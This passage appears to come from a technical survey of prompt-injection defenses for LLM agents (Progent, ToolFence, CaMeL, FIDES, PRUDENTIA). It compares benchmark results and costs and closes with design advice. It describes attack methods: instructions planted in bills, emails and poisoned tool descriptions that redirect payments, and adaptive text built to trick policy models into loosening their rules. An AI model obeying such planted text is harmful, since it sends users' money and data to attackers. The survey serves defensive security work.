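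An agent can also follow the policy and still do the wrong thing. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, even though the planner had mostly guessed.

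### Checking each call

Progent and ToolFence don't change the agent. It still reads all twelve emails and may well be fooled, but separate software checks every tool call before it runs.

Progent's rules apply to the name of the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes. For example, a rule for the inbox could allow the agent to send mail only to the manager's address. A developer can write the rules by hand or have a model write them for each request. Progent can run between the agent and its tools without changes to the agent.

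Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, and ToolFence does. In ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools writes a set of permits. For each argument, a permit requires an exact value from the request, requires a value from a named source, or leaves the choice to the agent. A call goes ahead only if

right stage of the task ∧ permitted tool ∧ matching arguments ∧ uses remaining > 0

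Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The permit requires the recipient to come from that bill and allows only one payment. If an instruction in another message leads the agent to try to pay a different account, the check blocks the payment. It also blocks a second payment to the correct account. But if the attacker can edit the bill, a payment to the attacker's account passes the check because the account comes from the permitted file.

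The user can also introduce the wrong value. In a test of 285 unauthorized calls, ToolFence's full set of checks let five through, all from one banking task. In that task, the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's, so the account looked like the user's own choice.

If the permits omit a step the task needs, a separate model can review the proposed call and add a permit for it. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, utility under attack fell from 44% to 36% when Li, Cao and Xiao turned these reviews off. Turning off the argument checks raised attack success from 5% to 24%.

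### AgentDojo results and running costs

Ji and colleagues tested several designs with GPT-4o against the same four static attacks. Li, Cao and Xiao did the same with Qwen3-Max and six attacks. The table shows utility on harmless tasks.

| Design | GPT-4o: utility | GPT-4o: ASR | Qwen3-Max: utility | Qwen3-Max: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Tool filter | 70.1% | 2.4% | 48.3% | 1.5% |
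| CaMeL | 59.8% | 1.2% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Progent, rules written by hand | 72.2% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 77.3% | 2.7% | – | – |
| ToolFence | – | – | 64.3% | 0.0% |

FIDES, which is similar to CaMeL, completed about 52% of harmless tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent.

Ji and colleagues say the handwritten Progent rules incorporate substantial prior knowledge, so their score of zero is partly a result of someone knowing the benchmark, an advantage a real deployment wouldn't have. ToolFence's figures come from its own developers, who had more reason to tune it than to tune the tool filter or CaMeL.

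Agents lose less utility to these defenses when the planning model is stronger. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers measured 77% utility with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, compared with 84% without the defense. FIDES also did much better with a reasoning model than with GPT-4o, which often confused the names of stored values or failed to query the quarantined model.

The drop in completed tasks also depends on the kind of work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 72.5% of workspace tasks (email, calendars and files), compared with 75% for the ordinary agent. On travel tasks, CaMeL completed 25%, compared with 70% for the ordinary agent. For someone building an inbox agent, the workspace result is more relevant than the average.

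A tool filter adds one model call but can reduce total token use, because every later call includes fewer tool descriptions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it cut token use by about a third. The quarantined model adds a call for each query the planner sends it.

Estimates of the other designs' overhead vary widely. CaMeL took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary agent in Ji and colleagues' tests and 13 times as long in tests by Li, Cao and Xiao, who attribute the slowdown to repeated program writing. ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. Progent added almost no overhead with handwritten rules. When a model wrote the rules, Progent used 14% more tokens in Ji and colleagues' tests, but Narisetty and colleagues counted about 15 times as many model calls because their version also reconsidered the rules after each tool call. A team should measure the overhead on its own configuration.

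### Tasks that depend on the email

A program written before the agent reads anything can't adapt to unexpected results. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGIL* that such designs cut off the feedback an agent needs to recover from errors. They expanded AgentDojo to 496 tools, many of them near-duplicates, made some calls fail at random, and planted attacks in tool descriptions, results and error messages. Agents using these rigid defenses typically completed less than 12% of tasks under attack.

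Lin and colleagues' alternative lets the agent explore possible sequences of actions in a sandbox and checks each one before committing to it. A model first derives limits from the user's request. For a travel booking, it might allow payments to merchants but not to private individuals. A second check tests whether the proposed steps are necessary for the task. The system more than doubled the rigid defenses' utility under attack, but about 8% to 12% of the attacks on tool descriptions and messages still worked. Language models make both checks, so the system lacks the kind of guarantee that CaMeL or FIDES offers.

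AgentDojo misses much of this problem because, by Costa and colleagues' classification, only about 20 of its 97 tasks require the planner to see a tool output before choosing the next step. AgentDyn is a harder test because every task includes a legitimate instruction. Narisetty and colleagues report that when Progent, CaMeL and a related system called DRIFT were tested on AgentDyn, the defenses assigned unsuitable policies and blocked legitimate actions.

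The criticism applies most strongly to designs that don't let the plan change. FIDES can open an email and plan again, but it loses authority by doing so, and ToolFence can add a permit during the run. Neither can verify the reason an outsider gives for a request, which is the hard case in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument. When the user wants the agent to act on an outsider's instructions, someone has to approve either the instructions or the action.

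### Counting approvals

The loss of utility looks smaller compared with how many products already work. GitHub Copilot, for example, asks for the user's approval before doing anything beyond reading. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that earlier tests compared a secure agent that never asks for approval with an ordinary agent. To be equally safe, the ordinary agent would need approval for every consequential action.

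They therefore counted approvals. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that won't need approval. The table shows the results on AgentDojo's harmless tasks with o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
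| Labels and policies only | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals to FIDES's 37 and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73% compared with 76%.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an email, so that the planner can read it and still act. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of each of the ten actions. This saves time but makes a mistaken approval more harmful, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction gives the attacker's text the same standing as the colleague's.

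No attack succeeded in these AgentDojo runs partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject every malicious action. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests can lead people to approve without looking. On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without needing the user's approval, while attacks diverted the ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases. But the WASP tasks only involved commenting on a post or upvoting it, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote.

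### Who writes the rules

The checks can't stop an attack that the rules allow. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model that wrote Progent's rules correctly limited which file the agent could read, but not whom it could pay. Text planted in the bill then got the agent to send the money to a different recipient.

An attacker may also mislead the model that writes the rules. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of AgentDojo's tools, choosing ones the agent seldom uses. Each contained an instruction for the planner to use a different, sensitive tool first, such as the one that sends money. The agent never had to select the poisoned tool, because it reads all the descriptions while planning.

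Shi, Wang and colleagues tested tool filtering, two prompt-based defenses, and two defenses that generate policies, Progent and DRIFT. They wrote tool descriptions to mislead the policy generators. The defenses stopped some of the attacks, but attack success rates stayed relatively high. Their own system, Tool-Guard, moves a tool into a separate group when a call to it looks suspicious, so that the other tools' descriptions no longer influence how the planner uses it. With Tool-Guard and GPT-4o, attack success averaged 1.5%.

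FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL trust tool descriptions, according to Kolluri and colleagues, and their developers never claimed to stop malicious ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also exclude malicious descriptions from the threats AgentSentry is meant to stop. Trusting tool descriptions is reasonable when a company writes its own tools, but not when users can install tools from a public catalog.

ToolFence addresses this by showing the model that writes the permits only descriptions that the operator has reviewed. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools, it reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-Max from 38% to 6%, while CaMeL reduced it to 12% and the tool filter to 10%. A developer can also write the rules for payments and outgoing mail by hand, since an agent usually has few such tools.

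### Attacks designed for the rules

Most results for privilege separation come from static attacks, which made many filters look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent. Their firm, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle, so it had an interest in a good result. The team used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to run the agent and write Progent's rules, and ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments.

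The attack targeted the part of Progent that reads untrusted text. After a tool call, a model may loosen the rules if the output suggests that the task needs another step. The planted text therefore presented the attacker's action as necessary and already approved.

| Environment | No defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
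| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one on average, probably because the agent followed its gentler wording less often. It was a single handwritten template that nobody revised after failures, so it was far weaker than the searches that broke the filters. The workspace results don't test Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defense. Progent also cut average utility under attack from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

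Ji and colleagues targeted the structure of the defenses rather than searching for better wording. They had a language model rewrite AgentDojo's attacks to use the same tools as the user's task. Successful attacks rose from 1.1% to 3.1% of 949 cases against the tool filter, and from about 1% to 2% against CaMeL, which still ran without its policies. These rates are low, but the attacker had only one try at each case.

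Attacks spread over many steps succeeded much more often. On AgentLAB with Qwen3-Max, attack success was 76% without a defense, 40% with the tool filter, 35% with CaMeL and 29% with ToolFence. The model reviewing ToolFence's permits may approve a harmful action once it looks like a required part of the work. A rule that no model can loosen during the run would prevent this, but would also stop some legitimate work.

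### Choosing a design for the agent

The choice depends on whether the agent reads text from strangers, can access private data, and can send data out or change anything. An agent that summarizes public web pages only reads text from strangers. Separating its privileges would help little, because the main risk is a false summary, which none of these designs prevents.

An agent that summarizes its owner's private inbox reads private data and strangers' text, but it doesn't need to send mail. The developer should leave out the sending tool permanently, which is safer than having a model remove it for each request. The display also must not load outside images or links, because the EchoLeak attack leaked data through an image without any sending tool.

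If the agent also sends mail to people the user names, the easiest defense to add to an existing agent is a per-call rule that takes the recipient from the user's request. The rule keeps the attacker from choosing the address, but an agent that follows an injection could still put private text in a message to a permitted recipient. FIDES's reader lists can prevent that when the organization knows who may read each document. CaMeL or FIDES suits a new system whose tasks rarely require the agent to follow instructions in emails.

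An assistant that acts on incoming requests needs a person to approve some of its actions. The developer can let it draft replies, create private calendar entries and answer known contacts on its own, but require approval for payments, new recipients and attachments. Outlook's rule is stricter and requires the user to send each draft. The approval screen should show the recipient and the source of the request, taken from the software's own records rather than the model's description.

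A coding agent has to change its plan after almost every test or error message, so a fixed program would prevent much of its work. A more practical approach is to run the agent in a container with no publishing credentials and no access to caches that other jobs use, and to have a person approve each release. Access to such a cache was the weak point in Cline's setup.
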